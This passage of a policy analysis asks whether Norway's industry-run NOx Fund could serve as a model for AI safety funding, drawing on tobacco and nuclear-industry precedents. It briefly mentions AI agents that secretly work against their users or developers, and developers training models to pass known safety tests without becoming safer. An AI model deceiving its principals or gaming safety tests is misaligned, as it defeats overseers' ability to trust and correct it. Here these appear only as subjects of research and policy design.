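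The estimate is also awkward for the Fund because, if it is right, more than a third of the yearly cuts the Fund has credited since 2008 would last only as long as firms face a charge on NOx.

### What the industry associations asked for

Offshore Norge, which represents the oil industry, and the Federation of Norwegian Industries both replied that the tax should end on 1 January 2030, not in 2028. Both did so on the condition that the state extend the NOx agreement for 2028 and 2029, so that their members would not have to pay the tax in those years.

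Offshore Norge argued that ending the tax in 2028 would put the 2030 limit at risk. Besides the 20,000 tonnes, it expected firms to abandon planned projects worth 3,500 to 6,500 tonnes a year, especially expensive ones that take a long time to pay for themselves. Adding these losses to the ministry's projection gives the following results:

| Assumption | Emissions in 2030 | Compared with a limit of 99,000 tonnes |
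|---|---|---|
| Ministry's projection | 91,200 tonnes | 7,800 below |
| Existing cuts of 20,000 tonnes lost | 111,200 tonnes | 12,200 above |
| Planned cuts also lost | 114,700–117,700 tonnes | 15,700–18,700 above |

The last row applies only if the projection already includes the planned projects. The ministry's projection may also be too high. Emissions fell by about 7,000 tonnes a year over the past decade. If that continued from 2024, they would be about 78,500 tonnes in 2030, and Norway could lose the 20,000 tonnes of reductions and still be just below the limit. But the Fund's own projects contributed to that trend, so it might not continue without them. Offshore Norge, citing the Fund's reply of 29 June, also raises the possibility that actual emissions are higher than the ministry believes.

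Even if DNV is right, the excess would be temporary. With 20,000 tonnes added to every year, the ministry's projection would still fall below 99,000 tonnes by about 2034.

The larger problem for the associations is that the limit applies from 2030 onwards. If the tax ends on the first day of 2030, shipowners can switch off their SCR systems just as the new limit takes effect. Waiting until 2030 therefore helps only if firms use the extra two years to make lasting cuts.

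Offshore Norge suggests that the Fund could help replace engines on existing ships with ones that emit little NOx without further incentives. The Fund could also require firms that receive new grants to keep using the equipment for longer, for example until 2035. These suggestions are sensible, but the Fund could have attached such a requirement to its earlier grants too.

There are cheaper ways to keep SCR systems running. At 6 kroner per kilogram of NOx removed, the urea needed to cut 20,000 tonnes would cost 120 million kroner a year. The Fund could pay for several years of urea from its uncommitted capital. A tax without an exemption would also give owners enough reason to keep running the systems, but neither association asked for that. Offshore Norge insists that if the tax continues, the agreement must continue too.

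Norsk Industri's *Kvittering på innsendt svar på Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften* (2026) accepts that there are good reasons to abolish the tax, since it has largely achieved its purpose. The federation mainly wants an orderly transition, in which firms can finish their projects and the authorities consider what to keep from the Fund. It overstates the Fund's role by calling it the only policy that helps industry cut NOx, because the pollution authorities can also order a factory to clean its exhaust.

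The associations have reasons to want payments to continue for two more years, even though ending them would save their members 1 billion kroner a year. Some members have already paid into the Fund and are waiting for their grants. The associations also own the Fund and would lose influence if it closed. And if Norway missed its 2030 limit, the government might respond with stricter rules or a tax without an exemption.

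Offshore Norge also objected to the collective penalty, arguing that because the government has changed the conditions, firms should not have to pay if they exceed the 2026–2027 ceiling. A firm might well cancel an investment in 2027 if it expects the tax to end the following January. But the fee and the penalty both apply until the end of 2027, so owners would still have a reason to run the equipment they already have. The objection would justify some leniency over cancelled projects, but not a general exemption from the penalty.

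### The decision still to come

The ministry prefers 1 January 2028 for a possible repeal, because the current agreement and ESA's approval of the exemption both expire at the end of 2027. If the government chooses 2030 instead and wants to keep the exemption until then, it will need ESA's approval again. The government must propose any repeal in a state budget, and Parliament must approve it.

Parliament sets the NOx tax each year, so the 2027 budget did not have to settle whether to repeal it in January 2028. The government can propose the repeal in the budget it presents in October 2027. Shipowners would then have less than three months between the formal proposal and the end of the tax, although the contract requires the Fund to give them three months' notice even to raise its fee.

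## How a fund of this kind would work for AI developers

The Norwegian Fund can collect fees because any firm that leaves it has to pay the tax. The leading AI developers also have a shared safety fund, but they pay into it voluntarily and would owe nothing if they stopped.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. The AI Safety Fund began that October with money from the four companies, three philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts the total at more than $10 million.

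The fund's main purpose, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, was to support new tests for dangerous capabilities. These include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund with advice from independent experts. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund since then.

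The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, 11 recipients shared a little over $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. More than 100 had applied. Among the recipients, Apollo Research is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users or developers, and the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects on urgent problems.

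None of the 11 recipients is a contributing company. Unlike a member of the Norwegian Fund, a developer that pays into the AI Safety Fund gets no help with the cost of its own security, though it may benefit from the research. For example, the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes as a way to find out whether models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses. Every developer needs to know this about its models and can use the existing test instead of developing its own.

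The AI Safety Fund is tiny compared with its contributors. In June, Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* that Anthropic alone had announced an initial $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy. That is about 20 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its contributors since 2023. The Norwegian Fund's 1 billion kroner a year is roughly $100 million.

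### Who wants developers to pay for safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists several proposals that would require developers to reserve part of their resources for safety. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants a minimum share of each developer's computing power, or compute, to go to safety research that outsiders can inspect. In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI.

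Other proposals would use the tax system. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) propose tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI products. Developers that failed to comply with safety requirements would pay rising tax penalties, and the state would spend the proceeds on public research on AI safety. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has also designed a tax credit for safety research. Like the Norwegian grants, a credit rewards spending on safeguards, but the treasury pays for it directly.

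A levy could also pay for supervision. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on AI companies could give regulators a steadier income than yearly budgets do. They point to the fees from tobacco companies that help fund US tobacco regulation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will introduce a charge of this kind. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the largest AI developers will share the state's cost of administering the act. The money will not pay for safeguards at the companies.

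*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) is a more theoretical proposal for an intermediary that helps competing developers share compute and data. Because cooperation could speed up AI progress, the intermediary would charge a fee that covers the extra risk of catastrophe.

The best-known levy proposals in the US Congress are mainly about workers and the distribution of wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren want to use tax revenue to help workers. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund that technology firms would pay into, but it would support workers, infrastructure and environmental work.

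These proposals include taxes, tax credits, spending duties and voluntary funds. None follows the Norwegian model, which would let developers avoid a tax by paying a lower fee to a fund of their own that subsidises their safeguards.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Microsoft, which contributed to the AI Safety Fund, did not sign.

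*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should also assess it, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

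The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed on:

| Promise by each company | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Give some of its own staff the job of watching over model safety | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
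| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Apply a first set of minimum standards to these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members review whether it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, so a company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment but no fine.

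Norway's sulphur agreement also worked without sanctions, but the state could have brought back the sulphur tax. The accord did not exempt AI companies from any existing charge. It says laws may eventually make sense, but that is a weak threat from a president who has resisted new AI safety rules.

### The Norwegian scheme, part by part

Something similar to each part of the Norwegian scheme exists in AI policy, at least as a proposal:

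| Norwegian scheme | Nearest AI equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A tax per kilogram that firms want to avoid | Proposed taxes on AI use or compute | A law, and a tax base that follows risk |
| A lower fee to the Fund | Contributions to the AI Safety Fund | An exemption from a larger charge in return |
| A list of equipment that qualifies for grants | The research areas in ARI's tax credit | A maximum price for each result |
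| Checks by DNV before payment | Outside auditors under the accord | A common standard for passing |
| A ceiling on total emissions | Proposed minimum shares of compute for safety | A total that outsiders can verify |
| Tax for all participants if they exceed the ceiling | New York's fines for individual developers | Shared liability |

Norway taxed something close to the harm it wanted to reduce, but an AI tax would have to use a rougher measure. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, when a company sells use of the model. They outline audits that begin with outside checks of the token count and end with inspections of the company's own systems. Faivre and Cen object that a token tax misses the training of new models, where some of the greatest risks arise. A tax on each hour of chip time would cover both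 training and use. It would also have to apply to companies' own data centres, or the largest developers could avoid it by building more of them.

Congress could pass such a tax with a simple majority through the procedure it uses for budgets, while most other laws need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. The timing of the tax also matters, because AI developers negotiating before it existed would, unlike the Norwegian associations, gain from every month without an agreement.

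The fund could charge its fee on the same chip-hours as the tax, so the developers with the most compute would pay the most. Contributions to the AI Safety Fund follow no such formula. New York will charge developers proportional shares of its costs, but paying does not exempt them from anything.

An AI fund that pays most of the cost of safeguards would need a narrower list than ARI's tax credit, which covers eight areas of research, including security, transparency, data privacy and methods for making AI follow human values. With a list that broad, a company could present much of its ordinary engineering and legal work as safety research. The Norwegian Fund supported only technical measures, and it limited its support per kilogram of NOx, which gave buyers a reason to resist inflated prices. An AI fund could limit only the share of the cost it paid. Inflated bills would be even harder to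 prevent when a developer does the work itself, because the developer decides how much of its engineers' time and its own chips to charge to the project.

The accord's auditors could do the verification work that DNV did, but DNV worked for the Fund, while each AI company will hire its own auditor. An AI fund could choose the auditors itself and have them all run the same tests. It could also hold back part of each grant until the safeguard passed, as Norway's sulphur fund does with a quarter of the money.

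As their target, the participants could promise to spend, say, 10% of their combined compute on safety research. Gan cites evidence that compute is easy to detect and count, and that cloud companies can tell training from ordinary use. It is much harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some projects do both. A target for fewer accidents would be easier to state. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the fund could count those reports. But serious incidents are rare, and developers that could lose money over each one would have less reason to look for them.

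New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so even the higher fine is less than 0.6% of yearly revenue. Under the Norwegian formula, every participant must pay the full tax if emissions exceed the target by a large amount.

### An example with invented numbers

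Suppose six developers each use 1 billion hours of chip time a year. The state introduces a levy of $0.40 per hour, so the six would owe $2.4 billion a year, or $400 million each. Developers that join an agreement are exempt and instead pay $0.10 per hour, a quarter of the levy, into a fund. The fund covers 75% of the cost of approved safeguards. All these numbers are invented.

Each developer pays the fund $100 million a year, for a total of $600 million. With this, the fund can support safeguards that cost $800 million, and the developers pay the other $200 million themselves. In total they spend $800 million, a third of what the levy would have cost them, and the state gives up $2.4 billion.

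One of them, Developer A, is considering a $40 million security system to stop thieves from copying its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The fund would pay $30 million.

| | Levy without a fund | Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's yearly charge | $400 million | $100 million |
| Developer A's cost for the security system | $40 million | $10 million |
| Charge saved by installing the system | 0 | 0 |
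| Charge saved by using 10% fewer chip-hours | $40 million | $10 million |

In Norway, a fee of a quarter of the tax combined with a 75% grant gives a firm as much reason to buy equipment as the full tax would, because the equipment also lowers the fee it owes. A levy on chip-hours would only raise money, leaving the subsidy to provide the whole incentive, because the security system doesn't change Developer A's chip-hours. Without the subsidy, Developer A would buy the system only if the protection were worth at least $40 million to the company. With it, $10 million is enough.

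The state would have to charge for risk itself to get the Norwegian result. Suppose an agency gave Developer A a risk score of 100 points and charged $4 million per point. If the security system removed 10 points, Developer A would save $40 million in levy, which is what the system cost. With a fee of $1 million per point and a 75% grant, Developer A would save $10 million in fees and pay $10 million for the system, so it would make the same decision in both cases. But the agency would first have to know that the system removed 10 points.

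### There is no kilogram of AI risk

Nobody can currently make that calculation. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of catastrophic AI risks inherently speculative. Gan estimates the benefit of safety research, but the estimates depend on an assumed starting risk that an auditor could not check. In Gan's model, extra research lowers the chance of catastrophe during a period of very rapid AI progress from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, depending on which starting risk is assumed.

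Using a test score in place of risk creates other problems. Faivre and Cen discuss tax reductions for models that do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that developers might satisfy the test without making their models much safer. For instance, a developer could train a model to refuse the dangerous requests in a known test, but not similar requests worded differently.

The best reply is for the fund to pay for safeguards that outsiders can check without estimating how much risk they remove. The fund could hire attackers to try to steal Developer A's model weights, and pay the last part of the grant only if the attackers failed. It could pay for a fixed number of weeks of outside testing before each major release. Some safeguards have to keep running, as SCR does, so an auditor could use system logs to check whether a developer had left its monitoring switched on, much as DNV used urea consumption.

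Such checks would show that a safeguard works as designed, but not how much harm it prevents. The Norwegian Fund did not measure harm either, but cutting a kilogram of NOx is an improvement anywhere. A safeguard against theft of model weights does nothing about the main danger if that danger comes from a developer's own model, so an AI fund could follow its own spending rules and still fail to reduce the largest risk.

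### Six developers instead of 900 firms

If the emissions of a shipowner that emits 50 tonnes of NOx a year raise the collective penalty rate, it bears less than a thousandth of the added cost. In a fund of six equal AI developers, each would bear a sixth of the added cost it caused. Each developer would therefore have more reason than the shipowner to help meet a shared target, and it could more easily monitor the other five.

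Economic theory gives some support to the idea that a few rivals can restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can each race ahead, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady pace. In one possible pattern, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The company behind always races. If the companies are level, both pause as long as their models are not too far ahead of safety research.

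This kind of restraint requires each company to know how advanced the other's models are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a two-company model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain and companies keep racing if the risk is low. Developers can keep their strongest models unreleased for months. A fund's auditors could help by confirming what models each company has, if the companies give them access.

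A small group also has disadvantages. If one of the six left, the fund would lose $100 million of its $600 million. If the penalty were the full levy, one careless developer could cost the other five $2 billion. They might reasonably refuse to sign an agreement that made them liable for the conduct of a rival they could not control.

The state could avoid this by penalising each developer separately. Norway's collective penalty made sense partly because the authorities had few staff to oversee hundreds of firms. A regulator could examine six AI developers one by one, so it would have less need for a penalty that punishes companies for each other's failures.

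### Safeguards that developers would buy anyway

Norway could not determine how many subsidised projects would have gone ahead without grants. The problem would be at least as serious in AI, because companies have already promised much of what a fund might support and the law requires some of it.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a plan that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. California's law imposes many of the same duties. The six companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to form internal safety teams and hire auditors. A fund that paid for those teams would mostly save the companies money.

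Customers give developers another reason to invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a model bear some of the costs when it behaves unsafely, so they will pay more for a safer one. The developer can therefore profit from some safeguards without a subsidy. The paper finds that subsidies raise safety spending and profits but need public money, and that audits and fines need no extra funds but could slow AI adoption. An industry fund would pay for the subsidies without direct public spending, although the state would still give up the revenue from the levy.

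If the developers in the example would have bought half of the $800 million in safeguards anyway, the fund's $600 million would add only $400 million in safeguards. Each additional dollar of safeguards would require $1.50 in fees.

The Norwegian Fund refused to pay for emission cuts that the law already required. The same rule would be hard to apply to AI developers, because New York lets each company write its own safety plan and then penalises it for not following the plan. A developer that wanted a grant for a security system would have a reason to leave the system out of its plan until the fund agreed to pay, just as Norwegian counties had a reason to leave batteries out of their ferry contracts.

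A fund could reduce the waste by supporting only work that no single developer has much reason to pay for. Shared tests are a good example, because a company that develops one alone bears the whole cost while its rivals also benefit. Outside testing beyond what the law requires is another, because it may produce findings that delay a profitable release. Security is a harder case because every developer already wants to protect its models from competitors. The fund should pay only for protection beyond what a developer would buy for that purpose, such as defences against foreign intelligence services, and it would have to decide which measures qualify.

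### Secrets and competition law

Norwegian shipowners bought SCR from outside suppliers, whose names the Fund published. AI developers build many of their safeguards themselves, so rivals could learn from a detailed grant application how a model works or what its developer plans to release. This risk is greater when safety research also makes models more capable, because the results have direct commercial value. Publishing details of a defence may also help attackers get around it.

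The New York law lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from their published reports, and a fund could do the same. Its auditors would see the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality, while the other developers would learn only whether the safeguard had passed and how much the fund had paid. This would protect secrets, but it would also stop good methods from spreading, and helping them spread was one of the useful things the Norwegian Fund did.

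Developers do share some knowledge. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum invited outside comments on a common framework for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Competitors can benefit from describing attacks in the same way without revealing how they defend their own models. Shared tools of this kind would be the easiest thing for a fund to finance.

Competition law could also be an obstacle. It generally restricts agreements in which rivals limit what they produce or exchange sensitive business information. A joint promise to train fewer models could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. An agreement to finance a virology test is much less likely to conflict with competition law. In Norway, the state was a party to the agreement, and the ceiling applied to pollution rather than output.

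It would be safest for the legislature itself to authorise the fund and set any limits on training. An independent administrator could collect the companies' compute figures and publish only totals. With six participants, though, each company could still learn a good deal by subtracting its own figure from the total to get the combined figure for the other five.

### No reason to train or release less

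The fund in the example weakens the incentive to use less compute. By using 10% fewer chip-hours, Developer A would save $40 million under the full levy but only $10 million as a member of the fund. The Norwegian Fund had the same flaw, but the flaw may matter more for AI if the main danger is how fast companies build more powerful models.

Grants could even speed up AI developers. Research on making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. If the fund pays 75% of the cost of such research, it frees money the developer can spend on training.

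One answer is that safeguards can reduce risk without delaying new capabilities. In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in research on new capabilities, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Moving compute from serving customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The best policy Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point for the same loss of service to customers.

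That result is useful to supporters of a fund, but it depends on the developer's budget and on how well safety research works, which Gan has to assume. Gan calculates that taking compute from capability research becomes the cheaper option once that research uses more than about 64% of total compute. According to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, a policy that never slows capability research may be an expensive way to improve safety.

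Safety research needs chips as well as money. Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded the company's supply. When chips are scarce, a developer that receives a grant for safety research has to take the chips from its customers or from capability research. It would presumably make whichever choice hurt it less against its rivals. The fund could set conditions on where the chips came from, but it would then have to supervise how the company used all its computing power.

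The state could keep part of the levy. If participants still owed it $0.20 per chip-hour on top of the $0.10 fee, Developer A would save $30 million by using 10% fewer hours, three times as much as with the fee alone. It would pay $300 million a year, so joining would still save it $100 million, and it could still receive grants. This version would keep most of the levy's effect on training, though developers would like it less.

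Neither version would do much to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. By the time of release, the developer has already paid for the training, and the charge on further use is small compared with what customers pay. Norway's pollution authorities kept their power to give orders to factories, and an AI regulator would need a similar power to delay a release, whatever the developer had paid into the fund.

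## Whether the companies would capture the fund

Firms that pay into a fund can use it to serve their own interests in six ways. They can bargain for an easy target, keep the fee low, widen what qualifies for a grant, steer grants to themselves, exaggerate the results and lobby over the scheme's future. In Norway, firms gained most from bargaining over the target, and there is much less evidence that they misused the grants.

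### The Norwegian record

The environment ministry negotiated every target with the trade associations. The target for 2011–2017 stayed at 16,000 tonnes, although the ministry could have sought a stricter one from 2013. After the ministry raised the later ceilings, the first of them was only about 1,000 tonnes a year below the firms' estimated emissions in 2016. Better emission data explain the increase, so it does not prove capture. Still, the state gave up more than a billion kroner a year in tax for a ceiling that at first required only a small cut.

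The Fund's board kept the lower fee at 4 kroner per kilogram for ten years while the tax rose by 40%, as one would expect from a board that answers to the companies paying the fee. After the state put a ceiling on total emissions, the board raised the fee, which reached 11 kroner by 2023. The Fund said the first increase would finance more useful grants. The same associations still owned the Fund, so a firm target set from outside seems to have mattered more than who sat on the board.

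The board also helps decide what qualifies for funding. The Fund pays only for cuts beyond what the law requires, so stricter rules for ship engines reduced what it could support. It then added a separate programme for renewing the fleet. The programme may well cut emissions, since an old ship can stay in service for decades, but it also gave the Fund a new way to return money to shipowners as the existing one shrank. The Fund could instead have lowered its fee or concentrated on the most harmful emissions, but Grieg and colleagues point out that the agreements do not require it to put those first.

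The choice of grants looks less open to capture. The Fund supports nearly every eligible applicant and limits the amount per kilogram, so a board member can do little to help a friend or hurt a rival. Oil companies pay the most but received only about a fifth of the money paid out from 2018 to 2024. Grieg and colleagues found that the oil industry's measures were not significantly more expensive than those of other industries. They also found that the Fund can support even firms that do not owe the tax. According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, a firm in 2008 could also seek its own agreement with the environment ministry, so the associations' Fund was not formally the only way to avoid the tax.

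The Fund has more control over how it counts results. In *Technical advisory for the Norwegian NOx Fund*, DNV describes its work as independent quality assurance and says it has assessed more than 1,000 cases. But the Fund hires DNV, and the state does little checking of its own. The Environment Agency approves the emission factors that individual factories use in their reports, and it told Grieg and colleagues that this takes perhaps one working week a year.

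The Fund has also paid for evidence to use in negotiations with the state, such as a Vista Analyse study of what a higher tax would cost businesses. The title page of the study, *Næringsmessige konsekvenser av økt NOx-avgift* (Skjelvik, Lie and Hoel-Holt, 2024), names the Fund as the client. The firms thus openly used fees that had replaced a tax to argue against paying that tax. The environment ministry commissioned its own evaluation from Menon, which judged a plain tax the best alternative to the agreement. Two years later, two of the associations asked the state to keep both the tax and their exemption from it until 2030.

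There is no well-known scandal over conflicts of interest in the Fund's grants, but this is weak evidence that no such conflicts occurred. Grieg and colleagues state in a footnote that they evaluated the policy, not the Fund's own practice, and the Auditor General's 2008 report examined the ministries. Participants have little reason to complain in public, because they hope for grants and their contract requires loyalty to the Fund. A proper audit would compare the grants with board members' business interests and look at the applications the Fund rejected.

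Norway's Fund guarded against favouritism mainly by measuring each project's result in kilograms of NOx, which let it apply roughly the same limits to everyone. An AI fund would have no such unit, so it would depend much more on the judgement of the people who made the grants.

### How tobacco companies used a research fund

US cigarette companies once ran a fund that depended on such judgements. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* summarised research linking smoking to lung cancer. A year later, *Time* reported that mice painted with tobacco tar had developed tumours. The heads of the six largest cigarette makers met secretly at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953 to plan a response, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth*.

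Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* recounts that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton advised the tobacco companies to call for more research instead of denying the findings. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

The Council for Tobacco Research promised scientists freedom in their research. According to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, a wiki article critical of the industry, a scientific advisory board chose who received ordinary grants, and neither the board nor the companies were supposed to influence the work. The council funded a lot of real science. Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research* reported in 1998 that the University of Minnesota had done millions of dollars' worth of studies for the council since 1956.

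The council also paid for "special projects", which bypassed the advisory board. In its lawsuit against the companies, the US Department of Justice (2003) argued that lawyers recommended which of these projects to approve, that the companies accepted their recommendations, and that a committee of the companies' lawyers received reports on the projects. These were the government's proposed findings, not the court's. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) had already examined the lawyers' role in selecting research, using internal documents from Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco.

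In a 1966 letter reproduced in SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, a lawyer told the president of the cigarette company Lorillard that the lawyers and the council's staff were reviewing the industry's research to develop a master plan. The plan divided research into three categories, and the first was "adversary needs", such as dealing with Congress and lawsuits. One law firm advised both the council and two of the cigarette companies.

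A project chosen to help the tobacco companies in court did not have to be fraudulent. A scientist might do sound work on whether some lung cancers have causes other than smoking, and be free to publish whatever it shows. But if lawyers finance ten such studies and none on how smoking causes cancer, their choice of questions biases the body of research in the companies' favor, even if every scientist is free to publish.

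In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had broken US racketeering law. Her opinion includes a 1972 memo, quoted by SourceWatch, in which a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described the companies' strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* quotes her finding that the companies "concealed and suppressed research data" showing that nicotine is addictive. A later court order required about 200,000 shops to display corrective statements until June 2025.

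It took decades for the courts and leaked documents to expose all this. Until then, anyone who checked only the council's published grants would have found reputable universities doing respectable work.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It inspects its members' plants, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. INPO does not give grants.

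INPO's inspection teams combine its own staff with experienced people from other utilities. The industry helps write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. According to a presentation from the Washington think tank CSIS, when a plant does badly, INPO gives the company a confidential report and then follows up, if necessary with the company's board. This pressure can lead a company to replace its managers or shut down a reactor.

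Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. In a talk at Stanford University's CISAC, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credited its success partly to numerical grades, blunt language and the involvement of chief executives. He also stressed its independence from its members, its own board and the regulator.

A plant's grade affects what it pays for insurance. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners also share the cost of a major accident at any plant once the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. The blogger Devanney argues that they are in effect each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Like Norway's collective penalty, this shared liability gives each company a reason to care about what the others do. Unlike most Norwegian participants,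 a reactor owner can also send its own experts to look at another owner's plant.

INPO has a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to close. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the government's audit office (GAO), found that the industry had not created INPO to replace the regulator and that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. In 2010 the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for oil drilling. Its co-chair wanted one only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

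US nuclear plants have improved a great deal since the 1980s. A typical reactor then produced about 63% of the electricity it could have and shut down automatically about seven times a year. Output later rose to about 91%, and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns, according to figures from Ellis in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO rather than from stricter regulation or better equipment. They also measure something the companies wanted anyway, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is even weaker evidence, because such accidents are rare.

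INPO's confidential reports make it easier for a plant to admit mistakes, but people who live nearby cannot read the reports. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told E&E News that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh meant this as praise, but it also means the public depends on a private body for the most thorough inspections. The NRC and INPO work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the official US account of its nuclear safety.

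The pressure behind INPO may also be weakening. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, recommended streamlining the NRC's research, investigation and inspector general's offices in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). Several new nuclear companies are reluctant to join INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. They have no reactors that could benefit from forty years of shared experience running older designs, and membership is legally voluntary.

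### What made the difference

The tobacco council and INPO both began as an industry's answer to a crisis. The Norwegian Fund falls between them:

| | Tobacco council | INPO | Norwegian Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside threat | Lawsuits and new laws | Regulation, insurance costs and another accident | The NOx tax |
| Result that outsiders can measure | None | Shutdowns, output and radiation doses | Tonnes of NOx, mostly reported by firms |
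| Who makes the main decisions | Scientists for ordinary grants, lawyers for special projects | INPO's own staff | A board that answers to the trade associations |

An outside threat helps keep an industry-run body honest only if firms can escape the threat by becoming safer, and not by hiding what they know. Cigarette companies faced a far greater threat than Norwegian shipowners did, but it did not keep the tobacco council honest. Honest research would have made the threat worse, because a company that proved its product deadly would have helped the people suing it. A nuclear company that finds a faulty valve, by contrast, can repair it and go on selling electricity, and it avoids a much larger loss if the valve would have caused an accident.

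An industry-run body has a harder time hiding poor results when outsiders can measure them. Anyone can see whether a reactor is producing electricity, and a Norwegian engineer can measure a ship's exhaust. The council produced research, which is harder to judge because its value to the public depends on which questions it leaves out.

Norway's NOx Fund shows that a fund can work without an independent board if it awards grants by a formula and the state sets a real limit on the result. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and INPO is evidence only about independent judgement, not independent control of grants. But an AI fund would have no good formula for awarding grants, so it would need an independent board.

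### Why AI policy is prone to capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that help companies influence the rules: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. An official who wants to know whether a new safeguard works, for example, may have to ask the company that built it. The general argument is that companies will put more effort into shaping a rule than the public will, because each company has a great deal at stake and each member of the public has only a little.

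The companies also influence which dangers count as safety problems. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that current priorities in AI safety come largely from company-led initiatives and technical research, and that they neglect addiction and the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. A fund run by developers could easily adopt the same priorities. It might pay for excellent tests of whether a model can help someone make a virus, but not for tests of whether a chatbot keeps people talking longer than is good for them.

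Both subjects matter, but they affect developers very differently. A developer can respond to a bad result on the virus test by adding a safeguard. A finding that people become dependent on the developer's most popular product would directly threaten its income, as cancer research threatened the cigarette companies. So would research suggesting that no available safeguard makes a new model safe enough to release. The companies paying into the fund should have the least influence over research that threatens their income.

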